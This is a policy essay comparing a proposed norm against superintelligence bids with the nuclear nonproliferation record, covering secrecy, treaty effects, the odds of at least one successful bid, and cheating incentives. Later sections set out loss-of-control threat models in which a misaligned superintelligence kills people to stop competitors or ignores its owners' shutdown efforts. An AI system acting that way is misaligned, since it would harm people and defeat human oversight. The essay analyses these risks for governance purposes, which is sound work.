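An undeclared program could escape a norm against superintelligence bids, and the Israeli case suggests that how long it does so depends on who has to discover it. American officials identified Dimona within about two years of the start of construction. In 1968 or 1969, a year or two after Israel had a bomb, they concluded that one was imminent. The public did not see Vanunu's evidence until 1986, and there is still no official confirmation.

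An AI company would struggle to keep a secret as well as Israel has. Its staff change jobs, talk to journalists and have friends at rival companies. Israel imprisoned Vanunu for 18 years, whereas a company can sue or dismiss a leaker. The reports of November 2026 reached the public while both companies were still arguing about what to do with the models. At a guess, a commercial project might stay secret for several months, and a military one with few staff for perhaps a year or two. Both would stay secret longer if AI replaced most of the people who might talk.

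Even the shorter periods of secrecy are dangerous. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheater catches up with the frozen leader within a year, or in about half that time if it starts late, so its program would only have to stay secret that long. By contrast, Israel built a small arsenal in its first few years of secrecy, and other governments had decades to adjust to it.

If its government cooperated, a developer could deny having a program for much longer than it could keep the program secret, because rivals would have suspicions and leaks but no admission. A norm enforced only after proof would then fail as the nonproliferation norm did with Israel. Governments could avoid this by requiring developers to declare their strongest internal models to every party, and by treating a refusal to let evaluators see one as a breach. They would have to agree on this before anyone had such a model to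 hide. Israel already had a bomb when American officials pressed Rabin to say what "introduce" meant, so it had good reason to keep the answer vague.

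## How much nuclear restraint the norm explains

Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear bombs despite the nonproliferation norm. Many more states could have built them but didn't. Anyone who wants a similar norm for superintelligence needs to know how many of those states the norm held back, and how many had other reasons to stop or never wanted a bomb.

### Kennedy's forecast and the count since

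At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that unless the effort to ban nuclear tests succeeded, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India, which had exploded a single device, and there are nine today.

In Asterisk, Robichaud describes a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave Kennedy. It named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow as bombs got cheaper. Four of the eight eventually built one, so the candidates were well chosen. But only China and Israel had it by 1973, and the wider spread McNamara expected never happened.

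The gap between Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear states and the actual nine is a poor measure of what the NPT achieved, though people often use it as one, because Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and describing what might happen without one. Analysts of the time also tended to assume that any state able to build a bomb would do so, and this assumption persisted. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more candidates. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, complains that people who later predicted a cascade took little notice of research on why states had given up the bomb.

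It is more useful to count what governments actually did. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons program since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched one and ten got deliverable weapons: today's nine and South Africa. (Another version of Bleek's summary has 16 programs, which gives an idea of how blurred the line between exploring and launching is.)

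By this count, most governments that gave up on the bomb did so early. Fourteen of the 31 looked into building one but never started a program. Of the 17 that started a program, more than half (ten) built a bomb.

Success has also become rarer. Six states got the bomb in the 25 years before the NPT took effect in 1970, or about one every four years. Only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years. Some slowdown was likely anyway, since the states with the strongest motives and the best scientists tended to go first.

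### Fuhrmann and Lupu's test of the treaty

NPT members pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrains them. A government with no interest in a bomb loses nothing by joining, so the treaty's members may just be states that would have held back anyway. A two-part review from CSIS, a Washington think tank, begins with this dispute over the treaty's effect in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

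The second part, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the dispute is so hard to settle. Some NPT members never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology. In a few countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it. The treaty changes nothing for members that never wanted a bomb and may change a lot for the others, but researchers can't tell them apart because every government claims it never wanted one.

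Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Their data consisted of country-years, such as Brazil in 1985. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, given its other characteristics. Then they matched country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, to compare states that looked equally likely to join.

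In Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14 percent for members, nearly a sixfold difference. They also found that members were less likely to acquire the bomb. Earlier results were much less clear. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

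Fuhrmann and Lupu could match states only on things they could observe, and governments hide nuclear ambitions. If one of two matched states secretly wants a bomb, it is probably less keen to join the treaty. They calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

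The whole field also has few cases to study. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables that researchers had used to explain proliferation. He checked whether each one still mattered when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models fitted to some cases could predict the rest. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) summarises his results as showing that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. This is less surprising given that there are only 17 programs on which to test 31 explanations. The paper adds that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect.

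Later work has mostly found that the treaty slowed proliferation. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow reaches this conclusion from several statistical tests and government archives, though he finds that other states punished violators inconsistently. He calls the regime "both successful and fragile". In the closing chapter, he warns that membership is also associated with latent nuclear capability, so a long list of members could be falsely reassuring. In a 2024 article, Kaplow fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on others, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over the decades. A result from the 1970s may not hold for nuclear weapons in the 2030s, let alone for AI.

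The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but by less than a factor of six, because hidden nuclear ambitions would mostly make the treaty look more effective than it was. The norm could still have had a larger effect than the treaty. If the norm made a bomb less attractive to members and non-members alike, comparing the two groups would miss that part of its effect.

### What else might have held states back

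Maria Rost Rublee makes the case for the wider effect in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), a study of Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. In the 1950s, having the bomb marked a country as a modern great power. Rublee argues that the NPT helped make it a sign of irresponsibility instead. Some leaders came to believe their country was better off without the bomb, and others conformed because they cared what other governments thought. Robichaud also suspects that the norm mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure, since most members see little military or political use for nuclear weapons.

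The evidence for the norm's influence consists largely of officials' statements, and officials often give principled reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

Other scholars credit the United States with most nuclear restraint. The historian Francis Gavin argues that it has pursued "strategies of inhibition" for decades, using tools from alliances to threats of force to keep both friends and enemies from getting the bomb. Bell and colleagues see a growing consensus that nonproliferation has been a core part of American grand strategy since the Second World War.

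American sanctions seldom make a government give up a nuclear program, but Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions has deterred governments from starting one. Laws passed by Congress from the late 1970s made the threat believable. Leaders who depended on American trade, aid or troops could see what they would lose by starting a weapons program, so they didn't. In Miller's account, only isolated governments with little to lose still tried, and sanctions failed against them. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore misses the governments that the threat deterred.

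This argument makes a prediction that Miller could check, which matters because treating visible failures as a sign of hidden success could otherwise excuse almost anything. In data covering 1950 to 2000, states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policies were in place. His dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that this deterrent effect largely accounts for the decline in proliferation over time.

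In a roundtable on Miller's later book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), critics mostly accept that American sanctions worked but question how much he leaves out. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time, so the effect of those restrictions is hard to separate from that of the sanctions. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, whose cooperation the United States needed. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, likewise credits both superpowers with stopping suppliers from competing to sell nuclear technology.

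A deeper problem is that, by Miller's own account, dependent states are also more sensitive to norms the United States sponsors. If so, his measure of American leverage also captures some of the norm's influence.

Alliances could explain much of the same record, because a protected state needs a bomb less. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it had. In their theory, a state seeks the bomb when it faces a grave threat that no ally will reliably deal with, and succeeds only if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, to survive until the bomb is ready. The theory accounts for Japan, which hasn't needed a bomb, and for Iraq, which wanted one and was bombed by Israel. It is less able to explain why some states considered a bomb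 when they faced no serious threat.

Etel Solingen explains nuclear restraint through domestic politics instead. Leaders whose supporters profit from trade and foreign investment have good reason to avoid a program that would frighten investors and invite sanctions. Solingen and Malnight report that since the 1970s, decisions to abandon nuclear weapons have been closely associated with decisions to embrace the world economy. South Korea fits this pattern poorly. They date its economic opening to 1964, under Park Chung-hee, but his government ran a secret bomb program in the 1970s. It may have given up the program because American pressure threatened economic growth, but then the pressure also explains part of the restraint.

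Jacques Hymans argues that many governments tried to build nuclear weapons and failed through mismanagement, which is not restraint. By his count, all seven programs launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years. He blames leaders who bullied their scientists and meddled in their work.

### Sweden, South Africa, Ukraine and Libya

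Someone who thinks norms explain nuclear restraint would cite Sweden. It was rich, technically capable, close to the Soviet Union and outside NATO, and it began weapons research in 1945. The armed forces asked for a bomb in the 1950s. But the women's federation of the governing Social Democrats campaigned against it, public opinion turned against it, and the government kept putting off a decision until it signed the NPT in 1968. This all happened before Congress passed the laws Miller writes about.

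The norm may have been the deciding factor in Sweden, but the country had several other reasons to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. It was buying American nuclear fuel on condition that the fuel stayed in civilian use, and its military planners privately hoped for American support in a war. Its generals also came to prefer spending the money on aircraft.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to dismantle them. No other state has built an arsenal and then given it up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, so both the security explanation and Solingen's fit well. Some people suspect he also didn't want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. The norm mattered mainly because a country that wanted to be respectable again had to join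 the NPT, which South Africa did in 1991.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991, though Moscow controlled the means of launching them. By 1996 Ukraine had sent them all to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. The deal looks like a simple exchange, though the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the NPT affected its terms, because a government that kept its bombs in the 1990s would have been in the company of North Korea, whereas in the 1960s it would have been in the company of France.

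Libya is the hardest of the four cases to attribute to the norm. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the NPT in 1975 but kept seeking a bomb for most of the next 28 years. It bought centrifuges and a warhead design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and much of the equipment was still in boxes when Libya gave up the program in December 2003. Hymans explains why Libya had no bomb by then. Gaddafi's reasons for giving up probably included years of sanctions over terrorism, a wish for foreign investment in Libya's oil and the American invasion of Iraq that spring.

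### Which causes could restrain a superintelligence bid

Even a complete explanation of nuclear restraint would help only if the same causes could also restrain bids for superintelligence. Some of them clearly can't do so, at least among the states that matter most.

| Cause of nuclear restraint | Whom it could restrain from a bid | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | States that depend on American chips, and American companies if Washington chose | No one can apply it to Washington |
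| Protection by an ally | Japan, South Korea and other protected states | The United States and China have no stronger protector |
| Economic openness | Perhaps a few exporters afraid of losing markets | Growth is a reason to build AI |
| Badly run programs | Governments that mistreat their researchers | The leading developers are very capable |
| Norms about what a responsible state does | Any government that accepts them | Slow to form, with little record of moving the strongest states |

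If American coercion explains most nuclear restraint, the nuclear record offers little guidance, because the United States is the country most likely to make a successful bid for superintelligence. Miller's selection effect would compound the problem, since threats to cut off chips might well deter Canada or the United Arab Emirates but would not deter the two countries that depend least on others.

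Coercion could still work inside a country, because companies depend on their governments far more than South Korea ever depended on Washington. Miller finds in his dissertation that threats can stop even a program already running, if its leaders depend on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. American AI companies today fit that description quite well. This matters because several companies are already making bids, and Bleek's count suggests that programs are harder to stop than to prevent. But the president and Congress would make such a threat only if they had decided they wanted the companies to stop.

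A rule can also create its own supporters. CSIS notes that nuclear power station operators have an interest in their country's compliance with the NPT, since a breach could disrupt their business. Companies that make money from existing models might have a similar interest in compliance with an AI treaty if a breach by their government would cut off their supply of chips. Frontier companies, which expect to profit from the next model, would probably lobby against the treaty.

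A norm that changes what leaders want has an advantage over every other cause in the table, because it doesn't need anyone stronger to enforce it. If Rublee is right about Sweden, a government can move from wanting a dangerous technology to finding it pointless. Superintelligence might be easier to reject than nuclear weapons, since a leader who believes no one could control it has no use for it.

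There is much less evidence that norms can change what the strongest states want. The nonproliferation norm changed what Sweden wanted, but it didn't have to do the same for the United States, which could keep its bombs. The same goes for France and China, which joined the NPT in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states. South Africa gave up a finished arsenal, but only after its rulers had lost most of their reasons for having one. The nuclear taboo is a more hopeful precedent for restraining powerful states, but it grew out of the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Robichaud points out, and AI has had nothing comparable.

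### Time for a norm to form

The nonproliferation norm formed slowly. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and its membership grew from 46 to 91 by 1975. Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, after the Cold War, which suggests that by then the treaty no longer relied on superpower collusion alone. Robichaud estimates that a strong regime took three decades to build, and tells people worried about AI not to despair if the first rules look weak.

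That advice is less reassuring for AI, which is advancing faster than countries can build centrifuge plants. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year. The people who spread the nonproliferation norm had time to wait for diplomats to retire and governments to change.

Much of the tightening, though, came in bursts after frightening events. China's first test in 1964 alarmed both superpowers, and the NPT was ready four years later, although Coe notes in the roundtable that American policy had begun to shift in 1961. India's test in 1974 led to export controls and, by 1978, a much stricter American law. The discovery of Iraq's program in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. Each response took four to six years.

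At the nuclear pace, a shock this month would produce a treaty at the end of 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived that year if governments hadn't delayed it. Governments might respond faster to an AI disaster, as they sometimes do in wartime. Campaigners have moved very quickly by nuclear standards, getting from a one-sentence statement to bills in two legislatures in under a year, but the bills are unlikely to pass, so they don't amount to much of a norm.

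If time is short, it makes sense to start with measures that don't depend on anyone's values. Governments can license chips and inspect data centres before most of their citizens have an opinion about superintelligence, and a norm could form while those limits hold. Kaplow found that states are more likely to comply when few others have recently cheated, which suggests that even a few years with little cheating would help. But the United States and China would have to impose the first limits on themselves.

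## Why one successful bid differs from one more nuclear-armed state

The nonproliferation norm has failed several times, but the nuclear order has survived, with nine nuclear-armed states and no nuclear war. Campaigners against superintelligence bids often assume that their norm must not fail even once. Whether they are right depends on what made the nuclear failures survivable and whether anything similar would exist after a successful bid.

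### Why the nuclear order survived its failures

When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the United States already had about 30,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had several thousand. China's bomb made an attack on China more dangerous, but it didn't let Mao Zedong give orders to either government. North Korea is in a similar position today. Its warheads help protect it from invasion, but using one would probably bring down its government. Every state that has built a bomb since 1949 has faced older arsenals that could be used to retaliate.

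The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that each new nuclear arsenal had changed little. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) points out that American relations with other countries were much the same before and after those countries tested nuclear weapons. The United States became friendly with China despite its nuclear weapons. In 1980 President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India, six years after its test, even though India still refused safeguards on some of its plants. Waltz also thought that smaller nuclear states couldn't combine their arsenals to challenge a superpower, because using the weapons might be suicidal and no government would let another decide that for it.

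The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Those four years are the closest nuclear parallel to a first superintelligence, and they are mildly reassuring because the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe and blockading West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. But a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would presumably help its owner invent the next weapon.

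When the nonproliferation norm fails and another state gets the bomb, deterrence and the nuclear taboo still discourage that state from using it. After a successful superintelligence bid, there would be no older superintelligence to deter the new one.

### Waltz and Sagan on further spread

Waltz argued for decades with Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, about how many more nuclear-armed states the world could tolerate. Waltz thought the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared".

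Waltz argued that leaders in a conventional war can persuade themselves that they will win, or that losing won't hurt too much, but that they can't do this with nuclear weapons. It hardly matters whether an enemy could destroy two cities or ten, so nobody needs an accurate count of its warheads. He asked, "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Leaders don't have to be wise to see this, and Waltz expected it to restrain dictators and shaky governments too. Even if one side in a civil war fired a nuclear weapon at the other, he thought the tragedy would probably stay within that country. But he wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, because sudden changes can be unsettling.

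Sagan replied in a book the two men wrote together, which has the same title as Waltz's paper. In Sagan's chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, stable deterrence has three requirements:

- No state attacks a rival that is still building its first bombs.
- Each side has enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack.
- Nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission.

Waltz expected governments to meet these requirements because doing so is clearly in their interest. Sagan answered that military organisations, which have their own habits and rivalries, look after the weapons. Officers tend to see preventive war more favourably than civilians do, partly because their training emphasises military victory and leaves the postwar world to politicians. Sagan first looked for such problems in the United States, where civilian control is strong, and reasoned that they were likely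 to be worse elsewhere. He compared the Cold War to "walking across thin ice" and didn't think that two countries crossing once showed that others could do it safely.

In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010), Waltz overstated his case by claiming that states with nuclear weapons "have never fought one another". In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan cited the Kargil War of 1999, in which more than 1,000 Indian and Pakistani soldiers died. He blamed Pakistan's bomb for the war, because Pakistani generals thought it would protect them while they slipped troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir. Soviet and Chinese soldiers had also fought on their border in 1969. Neither conflict became a nuclear war, or even a large conventional one, so a weaker version of Waltz's claim still holds.

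The long absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the argument either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 percent chance of avoiding it for 81 years (0.99^81 ≈ 0.44).

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan over nuclear proliferation unfair, because a single disaster would prove Sagan's point, while Waltz's optimism has to hold up in every crisis. Yet even a nuclear disaster might leave most of the world intact. A war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people, but other countries could still change their policies afterward. The nuclear order can therefore survive some failures of the nonproliferation norm, and conceivably a failure of deterrence as well. Waltz and Sagan could at least agree that the danger lies in what states do with their bombs, whereas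 a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as someone built it.

### Domination and loss of control

People who think one successful bid would be too many fear two outcomes. One is domination, in which the builder controls the superintelligence and uses it against everyone else. The other is loss of control, in which the builder suffers along with the rest of the world.

The domination argument depends on whether the builder would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's power grid and communications with a cyberattack, but the rival would still have its nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent too. AI might reveal where submarines and mobile missile launchers are hidden, or make missile defences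 good enough to stop retaliation. The paper says that the only state with superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

The argument about loss of control applies even if nobody wants domination. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's interests, could kill everyone, either to stop them from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

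Some people building the technology share this fear. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about extinction, which is closer to the fear of domination.

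A government that hopes to dominate others through superintelligence has an incentive to cheat on a ban, especially if its rivals are obeying it. But if a government fears losing control of the superintelligence, holding back is in its own interest, as long as it trusts its rivals to do the same.

One sign that a government really had this fear would be its being willing to share its safety methods with a rival, since it would want the rival's engineers to stay in control too.

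Progress in safety research could weaken this reason for restraint, so the norm could be most at risk just as the technical problem gets easier. A halt based on fear of losing control is easiest to defend while nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Once researchers seem close to a solution, a leader might start to see a successful bid as a prize, and the other side would have to worry about being dominated.

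A government might also attack because it feared a rival's monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Waltz doubted that preventive attacks made much sense, because the attacker would have to keep repeating them or occupy the country. Israel and the United States have now bombed Iran in two campaigns, which supports his point about repetition but shows that the prospect of having to repeat an attack doesn't always deter governments.

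### The chance of at least one success

If one success is too many, what matters is the chance that *anyone* succeeds. Suppose there are *n* capable actors, each with an independent chance *p* of succeeding while the ban lasts. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Chance for each actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
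| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A norm that stops each actor 98 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once with 10 actors, and a 33 percent chance with 20. Keeping that chance below 5 percent with 20 actors requires each actor's chance of getting past the norm to be below about 0.26 percent.

The chance that at least one bid succeeds also grows over time. If each of 10 actors had a 2 percent chance per year of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed within five years would be about 64 percent.

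The NPT would fall well short of this standard. Fuhrmann and Tkach's data include about 22 countries that have had enrichment or reprocessing plants and have belonged to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, excluding South Africa, which joined after dismantling its arsenal. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb, a failure rate of about 4.5 percent. If 22 actors each had that chance of building superintelligence, the chance of at least one success would again be about 64 percent. One case is too few to establish a reliable failure rate, but it shows how a record that is good for a nuclear treaty could be poor for a superintelligence ban.

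The required reliability may be more achievable than it looks, because an actor that cheats can still fail. It has to make a bid, avoid being stopped and then solve the technical problem. If the chances of those three steps are 10, 40 and 50 percent, *p* is 2 percent. Cutting the first to 4 percent and the second to 13 percent would lower *p* to 0.26 percent. Most nuclear bids have failed at some stage, as Iraq's and Libya's did. Inspections and chip controls can reduce the danger even if the norm doesn't persuade everyone to comply.

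### Why the chances are not independent

The formula treats each actor's chance of success as independent, but AI developers learn from each other. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes a cheap new training method, and that each of 20 actors has an 11 percent chance of success with it and a 1 percent chance without it. Each actor's overall chance is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one success is about 25 percent instead of 33 percent, because successes tend to happen together.

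If 20 equal actors each have an average chance of 2 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 2 percent, if they all succeed or fail together, to 40 percent, if no two can ever both succeed. The lower number is only partly good news because, in the example, publishing the new method would make at least one success about 90 percent likely, and governments would have to stop many bids at once.

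One bid could also provoke others. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might start its own program, which would give it a higher chance of success than it had when everyone trusted the ban. An estimate of that chance made during a calm first year could therefore be much too low for a crisis.

Actors also differ in ability. Suppose the United States and China each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding and 18 other actors have a 0.5 percent chance each. The chance of at least one success is then 26 percent. Stopping all 18 smaller actors would reduce it to 19 percent, while halving the American and Chinese chances would reduce it to about 18 percent. With numbers like these, inspectors should spend most of their effort on the two strongest countries, which is the reverse of what they do under the NPT.

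### Why cheating pays more at zero

Suppose a treaty allows two countries 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly builds up to 1,800. The cheater gains little, because the other country's 1,000 can still destroy its cities. But if the treaty bans all warheads and one country secretly builds 800, the same number of extra warheads could be decisive, because no other country has any to retaliate with.

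This is a standard argument against abolishing nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) argued that countries without them would plan to rebuild them quickly in a crisis. He compared this to Switzerland's army, which barely exists in peacetime but could exist tomorrow if the government decided today. He expected former nuclear powers to have teams on high alert and targets already chosen among their rivals' laboratories. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and the first country to get a few weapons would use them to threaten or attack the others. He also noted that no country had nuclear weapons when war began in 1939.

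Waltz thought any sensible government would cheat on a nuclear weapons ban, because warheads are easy to hide and other governments might be cheating too.

Supporters of abolition have reasonable answers. Sagan thinks better verification could make disarmament safe, and in CISAC's *The Great Debate* he argues that the real alternative is a world with many more nuclear-armed states. A hidden bomb is also of little use without people to guard, maintain and deliver it, any of whom might talk. If other countries could rebuild their weapons within weeks, the cheater's monopoly might not last long enough to exploit.

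A ban on superintelligence would start at zero, which makes it vulnerable to the same argument. But zero would be easier to establish for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons, because nobody has a secret superintelligence to hide or knows yet how to build one. Schelling observed in 1962 that only "universal brain surgery" could erase the equivalent knowledge for nuclear weapons.

The advantage would shrink as researchers learned more. Data centres and unused training methods would be the equivalent of the rearmament plans Schelling described. Participants in a paused AI race could be just as nervous, because in Gan's model a late cheater catches up faster.

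Allowing everyone to reach an agreed level of capability, as OpenAI proposes, could avoid the problem only if going slightly over the limit brought a small advantage. A company that did so would then still have capable competitors, like the country with 1,000 warheads facing one with 1,800. But if the stronger model could speed up research on its successor, a minor breach might grow into a major lead before anyone noticed.

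### Why a first success might not be decisive

The argument for zero tolerance assumes that a first success would be irreversible, but there are good reasons to doubt this. A leading developer might not stay ahead for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the Americans. Rivals can catch up by hiring the leader's employees or stealing its secrets, and researchers can sometimes work out a method just from knowing that it succeeded. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American nuclear monopoly. An AI monopoly might last only months, and its owner would have to turn it into lasting power in that time.

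Nuclear weapons would probably also make this difficult. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI would help countries hide their weapons as well as find their enemies'. Underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, and AI could feed false images to an attacker's sensors. On this account, both sides would keep adapting, so a decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise.

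Here the formula for at least one success favors the defender. Suppose a country has 100 hidden warheads and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still 87 percent. To get that below 5 percent, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95 percent per warhead. Waltz thought that even a possibility of retaliation would deter an attack. As before, the chances may not be independent, because a method that found one submarine might find them all, and a cyberattack on the command system could disable every weapon together.

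Institutions could slow AI's effects too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but those drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

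This extends the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's technology think tank CSET, similarly argues that winning an AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit without a workable plan for turning AI into an advantage. A company with the best model might wait years for its customers, government and managers to make full use of it.

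If these arguments are right, superintelligence would be more like nuclear weapons than campaigners fear. The second and third developers would limit what the first could do, and a norm that sometimes failed would still be worth having. By reducing the number of bids, it would leave fewer dangerous projects to watch and more time to adapt to each success. Kapoor and colleagues would put much of the effort to adapt into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

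The case is strongest for the economy. Hospitals and courts can delay the use of a new technology, but a hacker doesn't need their permission. By Franzen's account, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If anything like that is possible, slow institutions might delay the benefits of AI more than they delay attacks.

The case is also stronger against the fear of domination than against the fear of losing control. A second nuclear arsenal can deter the first, but a second uncontrolled superintelligence would only add to the danger. Threatening to bomb a country may restrain its leaders, but not necessarily a system that ignores them. Slow institutions would still help if they kept AI away from weapons, factories and power stations, because people might then have time to shut it down.

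The nuclear record can't settle this. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, accepts that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but says its arrival "is not a given". If it did arrive, it might be hard to recognise. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and the Modern War Institute essay expects no equivalent for superintelligence. A government that might not notice the first success couldn't safely plan to tolerate it and respond afterwards.

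Tolerating a few new nuclear-armed states was reasonable because other states could already retaliate against them. The sceptics have shown that a first superintelligence might face similar limits, but that possibility is a weaker reason to tolerate one. Governments should aim for zero successful bids, without assuming that one success would make every other precaution useless.

### What delay is worth if the norm fails

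A ban that eventually failed could still be worthwhile if it allowed time for safety research that prevented a permanent disaster. As an illustration, suppose the ban has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would then last 10 years on average and have a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five. Suppose also that a superintelligence built today would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research reduces that chance by a quarter. If someone broke the ban after five years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent.

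Nuclear history suggests that learning to live with a dangerous technology takes time. Schelling recalls that the United States needed a couple of decades to learn how to protect its nuclear forces from surprise attack. Serious work began in 1957. The air force started keeping some bombers in the air, replaced exposed missiles and spread the new ones out so that one enemy warhead couldn't destroy several. The navy put missiles on submarines. If 20 countries had got the bomb in the 1950s, they would all have had to solve these problems at once.

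Delay also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. A long halt might postpone medical discoveries, and some people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have helped to cure.

Another drawback of a ban is that a norm mainly restrains people who take it seriously. The decisive first success with superintelligence might therefore go to an unusually reckless developer, working in secret with few safety experts. North Korea's bomb, by contrast, didn't give it control of anyone else, because other countries were already armed.

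Suppose that without a ban, careful developers would certainly build superintelligence, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. With a ban, a secret developer has a 33 percent chance of building it, and the risk of catastrophe if they succeed is 30 percent. The overall risk over the life of the ban is again about 10 percent (0.33 × 0.30), so the ban gains time but doesn't reduce the risk. If safety research during the ban halves the secret developer's risk, the total falls to about 5 percent.

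That is a good reason to publish safety research where even a cheater can use it. But publication would also make cheating more tempting, because the cheater would have a better chance of controlling what it built. Publishing is probably still the better choice if loss of control is the greater danger, but governments would then depend more on inspectors and chip controls, and could count less on a cheater's fear of losing control.
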